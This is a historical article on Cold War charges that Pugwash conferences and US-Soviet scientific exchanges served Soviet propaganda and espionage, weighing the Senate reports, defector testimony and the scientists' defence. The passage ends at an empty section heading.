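# Cold War charges that scientist dialogues served Soviet propaganda and intelligence

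## The meetings and exchanges that came under suspicion

From the late 1950s, American and Soviet scientists met regularly to discuss nuclear weapons and visited each other's laboratories. The best-known meetings were the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957. Critics in the US Congress, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the press charged that Moscow used such contacts to spread propaganda, influence Western policy and conduct espionage. The scientists answered that they had opened a rare channel between two hostile nuclear powers. Critics of today's talks on artificial intelligence between American and Chinese specialists raise some of the same objections.

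### From the manifesto to Pugwash

Pugwash grew out of alarm about the hydrogen bomb. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific, code-named Castle Bravo, was much larger than its designers expected and exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radioactive fallout. One crewman died. As Kraft, Nehring and Sachse recount in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (2018), the accident made fallout a public issue, and scientists began to dispute official assurances that the fallout did little harm.

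The British philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, and Albert Einstein signed it shortly before his death in April 1955. Russell read it to a packed press conference in London on 9 July. The manifesto, which carried eleven signatures, warned that nuclear war threatened the survival of mankind, urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully, and called on scientists to "assemble in conference" to assess the danger.

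Who first proposed a conference of scientists bears on the accusers' later claims. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who chaired the press conference and later served as Pugwash's secretary general, credited Russell in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001). The historian Geoffrey Roberts, writing in Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), traces the idea instead to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French Nobel laureate and Communist Party member who had lobbied for such a conference since the early 1950s. Russell resisted at first, telling Einstein in February 1955 that a conference would take a long time to organise, run into visa problems and end in disagreements that weakened its effect on the public. The call for one entered his draft after he had discussed the text with Eric Burhop, a London physicist who worked closely with Joliot-Curie.

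After Stalin's death in 1953, Rotblat and Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, started to prepare a meeting with Soviet colleagues. Both scientists were outside the communist movement. By 1955 they had an agenda, which the 1957 conference used, although a communist had put the proposal for a conference into the manifesto.

The organisers first planned to meet in New Delhi in December 1956, but Russell called the meeting off when the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising broke out. The group then turned to Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel magnate who had offered within days of the manifesto to pay for a conference at his house in Pugwash, his birthplace. Twenty-two participants from ten countries came, almost all of them scientists. Four were Soviet, led by Aleksandr Topchiev, chief scientific secretary of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the state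 body that employed the country's leading scientists. The meeting ended in broad agreement and a decision to carry on, though Rotblat had thought it would probably break up in disagreement.

According to Kraft and colleagues, Eaton agreed to fund the first, second and fifth Pugwash conferences before the organisers cut ties with him because Americans had come to see him as pro-Soviet. An Austrian foundation paid for most of the third and fourth. In the 1960s the host country's science academy usually paid, so a state body covered the cost of meetings in the Soviet Union.

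### How a conference worked

A five-man Continuing Committee ran Pugwash between conferences. Its first members were Russell, Rotblat and the physicist Cecil Powell from Britain, Rabinowitch from the United States, and the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn from the Soviet Union. The committee chose the place, the programme and the guests. Pugwash had no formal membership, and people invited one year were not guaranteed an invitation the next.

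Kraft and Sachse describe the routine in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (2020). Participants circulated papers in advance, then spent three to five days in a good hotel arguing over them in full sessions and, from 1961, in working groups on particular problems. The organisers kept reporters out and asked everyone to respect a rule of non-attribution, which barred them from telling outsiders who had said what. Participants could also talk at picnics and concerts and in small private rooms. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one conference.

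Pugwash met in private but announced its results in public statements. The longest of the early ones, the Vienna Declaration of September 1958, called for an end to war and the arms race, and nearly 10,000 people came to a hall in Vienna to hear Russell and other participants speak. Both the private meetings and the public statements exposed Pugwash to suspicion, because outsiders could not know what a Western physicist had told a Soviet one but could read a text on disarmament that both had endorsed.

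In principle the participants came as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves", as Rotblat put it. Kraft and Sachse point out that this was truer of some members of the Continuing Committee than of others. Rotblat and Rabinowitch were outsiders to their own governments, whereas Topchiev, who joined the committee later, and Skobeltsyn belonged to the Soviet political elite and had direct links to the Kremlin. An American could claim to speak for himself more plausibly than a Soviet scientist, who depended on the state for his post and his permission to travel.

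### The official exchanges and the smaller dialogues

The exchange programmes had a different standing because governments negotiated them. On 27 January 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on cultural, technical and educational exchanges. President Eisenhower welcomed it the same day in his *Statement by the President on the Agreement With the Soviet Union* (1958), hoping for "a better understanding" between the two peoples. The agreement covered ballet companies, exhibitions, athletes and films as well as scholars, and the two governments renewed it roughly every two years. In *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*, Robert Byrnes, an American historian who did research in the Soviet Union under one of the exchanges, regarded the exchange of graduate students and young faculty as the core of the programmes. These visitors stayed for a semester or a year.

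The American public was more willing to exchange scholars than technical experts. In a December 1963 Louis Harris poll that Byrnes cites, 69 per cent approved of exchanging young scholars and 24 per cent opposed it. For scientists and engineers, 34 per cent were in favour and 54 per cent against. The poll came a few months after the American and Soviet governments had signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, when their relations were at a high point.

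A separate agreement of July 1959 linked the National Academy of Sciences in Washington with the Soviet Academy. Each side would send about twenty prominent scientists to lecture and hold seminars, and would send others for study visits of a month or research stays of up to a year. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) reprints the text, which lists the fields each academy wanted its people to study. The numbers were nearly equal, with eighteen Soviet and seventeen American one-month visitors and six longer stays each way.

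The subjects matched less closely. Both academies asked for cancer biochemistry, influenza, organ transplantation and low-temperature physics. The Soviet list also included automatic control, aeroelasticity (how structures such as wings bend in moving air), gas dynamics, the theory of metallurgical processes and the latest American spectroscopic instruments. The Americans asked for solar physics, the study of lakes, weather prediction, conditioned reflexes in primates and some mathematics with engineering uses. Anyone worried about technology would notice that the Soviet list leaned towards engineering. But the lists also gave the hosts some control, because the visiting academy had to name its scientists' interests and the institutions they hoped to visit at least three months in advance, and the receiving academy had to accept them.

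The Dartmouth Conferences, which began at Dartmouth College in 1960 with money from the Ford Foundation, brought together thirty to fifty prominent Americans and Soviets, a minority of them scientists, for about a week at a time. When the sixth conference met in Kiev in July 1971, the American group included the banker David Rockefeller, a retired general and, for the first time, two senators. One of the senators, Frank Church, reported in *Interview with Kosygin* (1971) that the Soviet prime minister then met four of the Americans for nearly two and a half hours to discuss arms control, trade and other subjects.

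The other series, the meetings of a Soviet-American disarmament study group, was much smaller and closer to government. The group's leaders in the 1960s were Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who had attended the first Pugwash conference, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy and chairman of the Soviet Pugwash committee. Before the group met in Moscow in December 1967, its American members discussed the visit with officials from the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Almost all the Americans thought the best outcome would be to bring the Soviets into official negotiations, according to the *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967).

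The Moscow meeting was nominally unofficial, but participants on both sides held or had held government posts. Doty brought Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant, and Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists Soviet observers including a first deputy defence minister, a colonel general from the General Staff and an Academy official who was a colonel in the KGB, the Soviet state security service.

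### Why suspicion came first

Western governments had reason to distrust scientists with Soviet contacts well before 1957. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist who had fled Nazi Germany for Britain, joined the British atomic bomb project in 1941 and worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, from 1944. He gave Soviet intelligence a detailed account of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to fourteen years in prison.

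After the Fuchs case, a distinguished career and a reputation for sincerity were no longer enough to establish a physicist's loyalty. Physicists made up about 70 per cent of the first Pugwash conference, by Rotblat's estimate, and several had worked on the wartime bomb. Rudolf Peierls, who had brought Fuchs into the British project without knowing of his spying, later sat on Pugwash's Continuing Committee. But Fuchs had stolen secrets from a laboratory where he worked and met his couriers in private, so his case showed that a scientist could be a spy but was little evidence of whether conferences were a good place to recruit or meet one.

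The peace movement of the same years gave stronger grounds for suspecting Pugwash. Western officials had learned to look for front organisations, which appear independent but take direction or money from a government or party. The largest was the World Peace Council, founded in Warsaw in November 1950 with Joliot-Curie at its head. It grew out of a 1948 congress of intellectuals in Poland. Its supporters collected more than half a billion signatures, many in China and the Soviet Union, for a petition to ban nuclear weapons at a time when the United States was far ahead in them.

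Roberts, in Kraft and Sachse's volume, uses Russian archives to show that Moscow paid for much of this work through the Soviet Peace Committee, and that the party gave the two leading Soviet representatives written instructions before each meeting of the movement's leadership. In 1949 the movement condemned Yugoslavia after Stalin had quarrelled with Yugoslavia's leader. Roberts also found more give and take than people usually assume of a front. The instructions often repeated what the representatives had recommended after talking to Joliot-Curie and others. When Moscow pressed Joliot-Curie in January 1955 to withdraw his statement that nuclear war could destroy all human life, he refused, and he repeated it that summer.

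Joliot-Curie was also president of the World Federation of Scientific Workers, which scientists' associations from fourteen countries had set up in London in 1946. Kraft and colleagues call it communist-led and note that it opposed American nuclear weapons but not Soviet ones. From 1951 the federation campaigned for an international conference of scientists, and in January 1955, on its behalf, Burhop wrote to a hundred scientists around the world to propose one.

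Both bodies overlapped considerably with Pugwash. Three of the manifesto's eleven signatories were leaders in one or both: Joliot-Curie, Powell and Leopold Infeld, a Polish physicist who was a vice-president of the World Peace Council. Powell then served on the Continuing Committee with Skobeltsyn, who headed the committee that awarded the Soviet state's international peace prizes. Burhop helped organise and attended the 1957 meeting. Five years earlier the British government had withdrawn his passport just before a trip to Moscow, and newspapers that suggested he might defect had to pay him damages.

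These links show that communists helped to found Pugwash, but they are weaker evidence that Moscow ran it. In the late 1940s Russell had been so hostile to the Soviet Union that he favoured threatening it with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear energy. He insisted that the conference stay separate from the federation, and Burhop later stepped back for fear that his politics would damage Pugwash's reputation. An investigator in Washington could read such caution as proof of independence or as an effort to hide Soviet control, and could not settle the question from the membership lists alone.

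### The investigators and the four charges

Several American and Soviet government bodies took an interest in these meetings. The Senate Judiciary Committee's Internal Security Subcommittee investigated communist influence in the United States. It could call witnesses and publish its findings, and it issued reports on Pugwash in 1961 and 1964. The FBI handled counter-intelligence at home, watching Soviet visitors and keeping files on Americans it thought disloyal. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gathered intelligence on foreign countries and had no police powers. The KGB both spied abroad and policed Soviet citizens, including the scientists whom the state allowed to travel.

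Rotblat recalled that Western critics called people who met with Soviet scientists communists, fellow travellers or naive. These labels concern the motives of Western participants, which varied and are hard to establish. The critics also made four separate charges about how Moscow used the meetings, and these are easier to test.

Critics said that Moscow picked and controlled the Soviet delegates. If it did, a Western physicist who thought he was reasoning with a colleague was hearing a government position. Soviet records of how delegations were chosen and briefed can largely settle whether the charge is true. Even a delegate under orders can carry a message home, so control would not by itself make the talks worthless.

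The accusers also said that the Soviet government used the meetings for propaganda, by attaching the names of eminent Western scientists to statements that suited its foreign policy. Similarity between a Pugwash text and a Soviet speech is not enough to prove this, because many people in the West had their own reasons for wanting a ban on nuclear tests. The charge also depends on who shaped the wording and whether Moscow got the publicity it wanted.

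A third accusation was that Soviet visitors came to collect secrets, to judge which Westerners they might recruit, or to learn techniques that American export controls denied them. This charge needs to be considered separately for conferences and exchanges, because a Pugwash participant spent a few days in a hotel talking about arms control, while an exchange scientist might spend half a year in an American laboratory.

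The broadest charge was that the meetings weakened Western policy without changing Soviet policy. This could be true even if no delegate lied or spied, because democratic governments had to answer to public opinion and the Soviet leadership did not. Nor would KGB attendance at every session prove it. The relevant evidence is the history of the arms control treaties and what Soviet scientists told their leaders after returning home.

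## The accusers' case, from the Senate report of 1961 to the hearings of the 1980s

Some American scientists and newspapers distrusted Pugwash before the Senate looked into it. Sixty-six members of the National Academy of Sciences replied to Rabinowitch's survey of American scientists in the late 1950s, and thirteen opposed the meetings because they distrusted Soviet intentions or doubted that scientists were fit to discuss disarmament. After the sixth conference met in Moscow in late 1960, the Soviet scientist Evgenii Fedorov complained in *Izvestiya* that the American press was treating it as "some sly maneuver of the Soviet Government". Paul Rubinson, who recounts both episodes in Kraft and Sachse's volume, finds that American participants took little notice of such warnings.

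The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Pugwash Conferences* (1961) turned this distrust into a formal case. The subcommittee's staff wrote the 139-page analysis, published in May. They concentrated on the Moscow conference, asking who had taken part, how the meetings had begun and whether they were connected with Soviet appeals for disarmament. The subject had become more pressing since then because Wiesner, who had attended, was now President Kennedy's science adviser.

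James Eastland, a Mississippi Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Thomas Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, was its vice-chairman. Historians often name only Dodd, and Rubinson calls him the chairman and the analysis "the Dodd Report". Dodd was the more prominent critic of Pugwash, but *Setting the Scapegoat*, a New Republic article on the subcommittee's hearings about Cuba, describes Eastland presiding, with Dodd among the senators assisting him.

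The staff ended their report with fifteen conclusions. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reprinted all of them in its newsletter later that year and told readers where to buy the full text for forty cents.

### Founders and money

Three of the conclusions concerned the conferences' founders and funders. The staff wrote that some of the founders had long records of supporting communist causes, and that one was a leading French communist, a clear reference to Joliot-Curie. They found sustained hostility to the United States among the sponsors, and added that the meetings had depended on money from Cyrus Eaton, who had shown "strong and unconcealed sympathy for Soviet policies".

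The accusers had more evidence here than party membership. Herbert Romerstein, who worked for the House intelligence committee and had spent three decades studying Soviet operations, later collected some of the background in *The World Peace Council and Soviet "Active Measures"*. He quotes a resolution of November 1949 in which the Cominform, the body through which Moscow directed the main European communist parties, told those parties to draw scientists into the peace movement, along with trade unions, churches, writers and others. In 1952 Joliot-Curie, as president of the World Peace Council, organised a worldwide protest over a false Chinese and North Korean charge that American forces were using germ warfare in Korea. The council then sponsored a "scientific commission" to support the charge.

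An investigator who knew this history had good reason to scrutinize a new conference of scientists for which Joliot-Curie had lobbied. But a founder's record is evidence of what he may have wanted, not of what the conference became. By 1961 there had been six conferences, from which an investigator could judge whether he had got what he wanted. The staff partly allowed for this by writing that such people had started Pugwash only "in part", but their conclusions did not mention that its other founders included people with no communist ties.

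The conclusion about Eaton was also out of date. His Soviet sympathies were plain from his entertaining Khrushchev in 1959 and accepting the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, but the organisers had by then cut their ties with him. In the summer of 1960 the FAS newsletter carried a statement by Pugwash scientists that the Continuing Committee had declined even secretarial help from him for Moscow. The Moscow conference, which was central to the staff's analysis, therefore took place without his support.

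### Representatives of a state against individuals

The main argument was that the two sides were unequal. According to the staff, the Soviet Academy, which worked under Communist Party discipline, chose the Soviet delegates. The staff described some of them as "high-ranking, disciplined representatives" of the party and the Soviet military establishment. It said they had far more political, diplomatic and military experience than the Americans, who attended "merely as individual scientists". The Americans in general, it said, had "no clear understanding" of how communists worked in science, or of what tied an Academy member to the party and the government.

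This argument did not require any American to be disloyal or any Russian to be a spy. An American physicist arrived without instructions and gave his own opinion, which might differ from his government's and from other Americans'. A Soviet delegate gave his government's opinion or kept quiet. When they looked for common ground, only the American could change his position. A joint statement could therefore show American scientists departing from their government's policy, but never Soviet scientists departing from theirs. The staff, whom Rubinson quotes, conceded that Western scientists had sometimes argued strongly, but thought that they "have not been able to compete with their Communist counterparts".

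The accusers' best argument rested on the Soviet scientist's dependence on the state, which anyone could observe. The staff could say, without guessing at anyone's motives, that American and Soviet delegates ran different risks when they spoke.

The staff exaggerated the contrast. Wiesner belonged to the President's Science Advisory Committee, which advised the White House on weapons and arms control, and was hardly a private scientist out of his depth. After the second Pugwash conference in 1958, he told the committee and President Eisenhower that a ban on nuclear tests would not endanger American security. He reported to the State Department after the Moscow conference. Rabinowitch, the main American organiser, was a Russian émigré and not naive about the Soviet Union. He often interpreted for the Soviet delegates because no other American scientist present spoke Russian.

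The staff also described the Soviet scientists both as skilled political operators who outclassed the Westerners in debate and as captives of "an inflexible political dogma". These descriptions are hard to reconcile. Discipline helps a delegation hold a line over several days, but it less obviously helps it persuade physicists, who are used to asking how a colleague reached his answer and can usually tell when he is not free to say.

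### What happened in the sessions

The staff charged that the Soviet delegation had sought "ideological leadership" at the meetings, tried hard to enforce unanimity, and exploited scientists' natural wish to cooperate across borders. Its aim, they wrote, was to place American scientists under an international discipline that outranked their obligations to their own government. Pugwash's founders thought that scientists could discuss disarmament well because they shared habits of thought across frontiers. The staff saw this shared outlook as a rival loyalty that Moscow could use.

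The staff then conceded that their conclusion about discipline and unanimity might not apply to the conference of December 1960. This was a large exception, because the Moscow meeting was the latest in the series and the main subject of the analysis, and the Soviet hosts had every chance to press their guests there. If nobody enforced agreement in Moscow, then enforced agreement was at most a habit of some earlier conferences. The staff deserve credit for admitting the exception, but they did not change their general conclusion.

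The staff complained that "a veil of secrecy" surrounded the meetings, and that the full proceedings had gone to Khrushchev but had never been published in the United States. Many Americans would have found this troubling, since a hostile government knew more than they did about a discussion of nuclear weapons. But the secrecy also weakened the staff's own case, because without access to the proceedings they could not speak with confidence about who had pressed whom.

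Rubinson, who regards the whole exercise as a smear, says that the staff's sources were merely favourable accounts of Pugwash in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*, the American communist newspaper. Even so, his description fits what the staff could know. They could find out who had attended, what posts the delegates held, who had paid, what the participants had said in public and how newspapers had covered it, but not what orders the Soviet delegates carried, who had drafted a disputed sentence, or how often a Soviet scientist had given way in a working group. The conclusions about founders and delegates concern matters the staff could investigate, while those about pressure and discipline concern matters they could not.

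The scientists could not easily correct this impression either, because their rule of non-attribution prevented them from publishing the arguments in which an American had held to his position.

### The inference from Soviet approval

The remaining conclusions dealt with the political use of the meetings. The staff wrote that, from the Soviet viewpoint, Pugwash was an integral part of a Cold War plan to discredit American nuclear policy and win credit for Soviet policy. They concluded that Bertrand Russell and the Soviet delegation had set a tone that weakened American scientists' will to resist Soviet aggression, and that others close to the conferences had tried to use them to pressure the American government. They also said that Moscow had flattered Eaton and some American scientists with honours, and that the Soviet press and the communist press in the United States had been "uniformly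 sympathetic".

The accusers mostly inferred Soviet control from Soviet approval, but the evidence would have looked the same if Pugwash had been independent. Nine of the first eleven conferences discussed some aspect of a test ban. The Soviet government was publicly calling for one, so Soviet newspapers had reason to praise any gathering of famous scientists who wanted it too. The American government was itself negotiating over a ban in Geneva from 1958. Stronger evidence either way would have been a Soviet scientist publicly criticising a Soviet position, or Soviet delegates suppressing an American proposal.

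The staff also made a concrete charge that was easy to check, that Pugwash had admitted delegations from communist countries the United States did not recognise. A Chinese physicist had attended the first conference, more than twenty years before Washington recognised the government in Beijing. Such a government gained some standing when its scientists met Americans. The staff did not explain why this small gain outweighed the chance to hear from a country that American officials had few ways of talking to.

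That omission reflects the staff's assumption, throughout the analysis, that any meeting that served Soviet interests was a loss for the United States. The scientists believed that both countries had an interest in avoiding nuclear war. If so, a conference could help both. The fifteen conclusions do not allow for that possibility, and no amount of evidence that the Soviets benefited could rule it out.

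### The test ban hearings and the 1964 sequel

The Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee held hearings on a test ban from May to August 1963. Conservative senators there made a more specific accusation, that Soviet scientists had been "lying" to Wiesner at the Moscow conference. Wiesner had returned from Moscow reporting that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy for a ban, but in September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing after a pause of nearly three years. The senators said the Soviets had been planning new tests "all the time".

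Unlike most of the fifteen conclusions, this charge identified an occasion, a listener and a later event that seemed to expose the deceit. It was also awkward for Pugwash's defenders. Either the Soviet scientists had known of plans to test and had deceived the man who was about to advise the president, or they had not known and their assurances, however sincere, were worth little. In either case, an American official had been relying on people who could not speak for the government that would decide whether to test.

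The tests are still weak evidence that anyone lied in the conversation. Nine months and a crisis over Berlin separated the two, and the Soviet government could have changed its mind in that time. It could also have wanted a treaty while preparing for tests in case the talks failed. The United States had kept its own laboratories ready and tested underground within about two weeks of the Soviet resumption. To show that someone had lied, the senators needed evidence of what the Soviet scientists knew in December 1960, and they had none.

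The same suspicion appeared in the Foreign Relations Committee's hearings on the treaty that August, which began with a long list of agreements the Soviet Union had broken. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, replied that the treaty "is not standing upon the foundation of trust". On that view, the honesty of Soviet scientists mattered less than whether the United States could detect violations. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19. Dodd distrusted Pugwash but supported a ban, and in May 1963 he had joined Senator Hubert Humphrey in sponsoring a resolution in favour of ending tests in the atmosphere and under water.

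Eastland's Senate Internal Security Subcommittee returned to the subject in the autumn of 1964 with *Pugwash Conferences Revisited*, a second staff analysis of 107 pages. It covered events up to October of that year and reviewed Soviet attempts to influence the conferences' work on disarmament. The timing favoured the accusers. In September Pugwash had met at Karlovy Vary in communist Czechoslovakia, and the Continuing Committee had announced that one working group unanimously opposed the multilateral force, an American plan for a nuclear fleet manned by several NATO countries. American scientists had thus joined Soviet ones in a public statement, issued from a communist country, against a policy of the American government. This matched the pattern that the staff had described in 1961, although some American participants had their own reasons for thinking the plan a bad one.

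Few members of Congress seem to have cared much about these charges. Rubinson found no comments on Pugwash in the *Congressional Record* for 1963 or 1964, and in 1962 a Democratic senator had praised it there. But the accusers still had an effect. When Wiesner and Doty asked the White House to send a message of greeting to the Karlovy Vary conference, a State Department official advised against sending one in an election year "because of congressional criticisms of Pugwashery". President Johnson sent nothing. Rubinson doubts that Johnson ran any real risk, but notes that Johnson, speaking about another matter, said an accusation from Dodd of weakness towards the communists would destroy him.

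### The charge becomes one of active measures

Critics were still making the old case when Ronald Reagan became president in 1981. *The Pugwash Connection*, a column from about that time on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, called the conferences one of the "cleverest fountainheads of disarmament propaganda" and claimed that the participants wanted only the United States to reduce its weapons. Its main evidence was that Wiesner and others had gone to Moscow in 1960, taken high office weeks later and then designed a policy of unilateral disarmament.

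The column misdates the first conference to 1954, and the sequence of events does not support its conclusion. FAS reported at the time that Congress passed a record peacetime defence appropriation of about 46.7 billion dollars in August 1961, while Wiesner was in the White House. That counts against the idea that the government was intent on disarming itself.

By then a newer version of the charge had begun to replace the 1961 one. It drew on the Soviet term "active measures", which American officials and defectors brought into public debate. Romerstein compares the term with the CIA's "covert action" but explains that it was broader, covering open as well as secret work. The KGB handled the secret work, such as forgeries and the use of agents of influence, who promoted Soviet aims without revealing their connection to Moscow. Radio Moscow, foreign communist parties and front organisations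 did the open work. The International Department of the Soviet party's Central Committee controlled the foreign parties and the fronts.

The shift to speaking of active measures changed what an accuser had to prove. In 1961 the staff had tried to show that Pugwash had suspect founders and fell under Soviet leadership. An accuser could now accept that a meeting was independent and claim only that Soviet delegates came to it with a task. This claim was more plausible, and it fitted how the Soviet state organised its work abroad. But it also broadened the charge. If open persuasion counts as an active measure, then so does a Soviet scientist's defence of his government's policy at a conference, or any speech by a Soviet diplomat. The label describes what the visitor's superiors hoped to achieve, but does not establish whether they succeeded.

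The House intelligence committee gave the idea its first large public airing in hearings on 6 and 19 February 1980. The 245-page record, *Soviet covert action (the forgery offensive)* (1980), dealt mostly with forged documents. It also put Soviet subsidies to international fronts in 1979 at more than 63 million dollars, including 50 million for the World Peace Council. U.S. News & World Report's *Department of Dirty Tricks, Soviet Style* (1980) noted that the CIA's study reached lawmakers as they debated whether to give the agency a freer hand in its own covert operations. The agency therefore had something to gain from a frightening account of its rival, though the forged papers were physical evidence that others could examine.

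Later writers often cite these hearings, usually at second hand, for the claim that Soviet delegates used Pugwash to promote propaganda. That claim concerns one delegation's conduct and is much weaker than the claim that Moscow founded, financed or ran the conferences. Some accounts nevertheless turn it into a finding that Pugwash was a front organisation, a much more serious charge. The figures on subsidies do not support that charge, since they concern bodies such as the World Peace Council.

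The committee held further hearings on active measures in July 1982, this time with testimony from a former KGB officer, Stanislav Levchenko. He had worked with Soviet front organisations before joining the KGB in 1971. From 1975 he served in Tokyo under cover as a journalist, recruiting and influencing Japanese officials and reporters. He was acting chief of the Tokyo station's active measures group when he defected in October 1979. He could speak with authority about how such a group worked, but he had less direct experience of scientists' meetings with Americans because his postings had been in Moscow and Japan.

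Levchenko appeared at the height of a dispute over the campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals. *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, an article by the journalist John Barron in *Reader's Digest* that autumn, told a mass readership that active measures aimed to secure Soviet military superiority by persuading Americans to give up new weapons. In a more measured account, the FBI told the House committee that an affiliate of the World Peace Council had helped to organise a huge protest in New York in 1982, but that the KGB had not significantly manipulated the American movement.

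### Arbatov and his institute

In December 1982 Levchenko applied the new charge to Georgi Arbatov, the director of Moscow's Institute of the USA and Canada and the best-known Soviet participant in talks with Americans. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation in Washington, published his report, *Unmasking Moscow's "Institute of the U.S.A."* (1982). The foundation's website lists it under the name of its fellow James Phillips, but the text names Levchenko as the person who prepared it and draws on his years in the KGB.

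Arbatov spoke good English, visited the United States often and appeared on television there. American newspapers described him as a senior Kremlin adviser. Levchenko wrote that this was a deception. The institute formally belonged to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, but the International Department approved its research plans and, with the KGB's help, supervised its appointments. One deputy director, Radomir Bogdanov, was a KGB officer who attended disarmament conferences in the West and looked for Americans who would follow the Soviet line. Another senior member had been a general in military intelligence. KGB officers used the institute to collect details about the politics, characters and finances of visiting American scholars, in case they later wanted to recruit them.

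Levchenko also said that before leaving Moscow on a trip, Arbatov went to the International Department, where its head or deputy head told him what line to take. In Levchenko's opinion, Arbatov was making himself more believable when he spoke privately to Americans about hawks and doves in the Soviet leadership or let slip an unorthodox view.

Parts of Levchenko's account were specific enough to check. He named officers, departments and procedures, and he could cite another defector, Galina Orionova, a former researcher at the institute. She had told the journalist Nora Beloff that the staff wrote papers for the Central Committee, the foreign ministry and the KGB without knowing which of them had asked. Levchenko said openly that he had learned much of the rest from talking to KGB colleagues.

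Elsewhere Levchenko relied on the kind of inference that the Senate staff had used. He took Arbatov's appointment as director despite a weak academic record as a strong sign that the party valued him as a propagandist. In 1981 Arbatov led the Soviet delegation to the first congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a new movement of American, Soviet and other doctors. Levchenko wrote that his presence showed that Moscow was using him to guide "leftist and gullible groups". Arbatov's presence proves that his government thought the congress worth attending, but not that he steered it.

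The charge had also reversed since 1961. The Senate staff had warned that the Soviet delegates were powerful men close to their government, whereas Levchenko complained that Arbatov was much further from power than he pretended. The institute, he wrote, had no serious role in the Politburo's decisions and influenced the leaders only indirectly. Both warnings may have been right about different people, but they imply different dangers. An American who met a powerful delegate might be outmanoeuvred, while one who met Arbatov might mistake the official line for inside knowledge and repeat it at home.

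Levchenko conceded that some of what Arbatov told prominent Americans might represent the Kremlin's real positions. This weakened Levchenko's conclusion, because it gave an informed listener a reason to keep meeting Arbatov while discounting what he said.

His argument about access was stronger, and it required no secret evidence. No comparable American could address a Soviet television audience as Arbatov addressed an American one. This was the same asymmetry as in 1961, now in broadcasting. In April 1981 the State Department retaliated for the Soviet refusal to let Americans appear on Soviet television by refusing to extend Arbatov's visa, which kept him off a public television programme.

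### Chazov and the Nobel Prize

The last big quarrel of this kind was over the physicians' movement. Its two presidents were the cardiologists Bernard Lown, of Harvard, and Yevgeny Chazov, who treated the Soviet Union's leaders, served as a deputy health minister and sat on the party's Central Committee. When the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the movement the Peace Prize in October 1985, critics pointed to a 1973 letter in which Chazov and other members of the Soviet Academy of Medical Sciences had publicly denounced Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and human rights campaigner. Sakharov had won the same prize in 1975 and was by then living under guard in the closed city of Gorky.

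Leading West German Christian Democrats, including Chancellor Helmut Kohl, asked the committee to reconsider, but it refused. Reporters pressed Chazov about the letter at a news conference in Oslo that December. The conference broke off when a Soviet journalist suffered a cardiac arrest, and the two prizewinners helped to revive him.

Chazov's critics had a signed public document, which the Senate staff of 1961 had lacked, so they did not have to argue from his friends or from praise in *Pravda*. The letter showed that an eminent Soviet scientist would help his government persecute a colleague, whether from conviction or because he dared not refuse. It also gave his Western partners good reason to doubt that he could speak freely about Soviet weapons. It was much weaker evidence about the movement, because Lown and the other Western doctors had not signed it, and the accuracy of their warnings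 about the medical effects of nuclear war did not depend on who shared the platform with them.

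## The scientists' defence and what Western officials wanted

Western scientists had been answering such charges since the late 1950s, mostly in letters and committee meetings, and they were franker with each other than with their governments. Rubinson (2020), in *American Scientists in “Communist Conclaves”*, follows the correspondence of the American Pugwash group, and Sachse (2020), in *Patronage Impossible*, uses the Continuing Committee's minutes to trace its quarrel with Cyrus Eaton.

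Rabinowitch defended the dialogues on the grounds that the detachment scientists acquire in their work helps them avoid the errors of partisans, and that colleagues from both blocs shared a language in which they could discuss even political disputes. Rotblat relied more on the physicists' familiarity with one another. The leading nuclear physicists of the 1950s were a small group who had read each other's papers, and he said that they trusted each other's scientific integrity. A Soviet delegate who was a real physicist would have found it hard to mislead them about how well instruments could detect a distant explosion.

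The belief is more plausible for technical questions than for political ones. A physicist's training does not equip him to judge whether NATO needs a nuclear fleet, and a Soviet physicist could repeat his government's line on such a subject without embarrassing himself as a scientist.

The scientists also pointed to the standing of the Soviet delegates they met. The delegates' closeness to the Kremlin had alarmed the Senate staff, but the American scientists saw it as a reason to attend. Wiesner wrote in 1987 that his Pugwash contacts were very important to him in the White House, when he was working for a test ban.

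In a May 1959 letter to Rotblat, Rabinowitch described two conflicting aims for Pugwash. One was to rouse the world's scientists and influence public opinion, for which Pugwash could ignore doubts about its respectability. The other was to give governments an indirect channel to each other, which required the trust of what he called the "establishments". He thought the channel was much more important. He wanted guests such as Anthony Buzzard, a former director of British naval intelligence, and Amrom Katz of the RAND Corporation, which did research for the American military. He felt the private meetings could do without Cecil Powell or Linus Pauling, the American chemist who campaigned against nuclear tests.

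In 1958–59 Pugwash sent a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists, including 5,000 in the Soviet Union. About 20 per cent of those in the West replied, compared with 83 per cent of those in the Soviet Union. Most of the Westerners who replied wanted small meetings on particular problems, while the overwhelming majority of Soviet scientists favoured large open meetings aimed at public opinion. The Soviet Academy organised the Soviet part of the survey, so the Soviet replies are better evidence of what the Academy wanted than of what its scientists privately thought. They give some support to the accusers' claim that Moscow valued Pugwash as a platform.

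### The break with Cyrus Eaton

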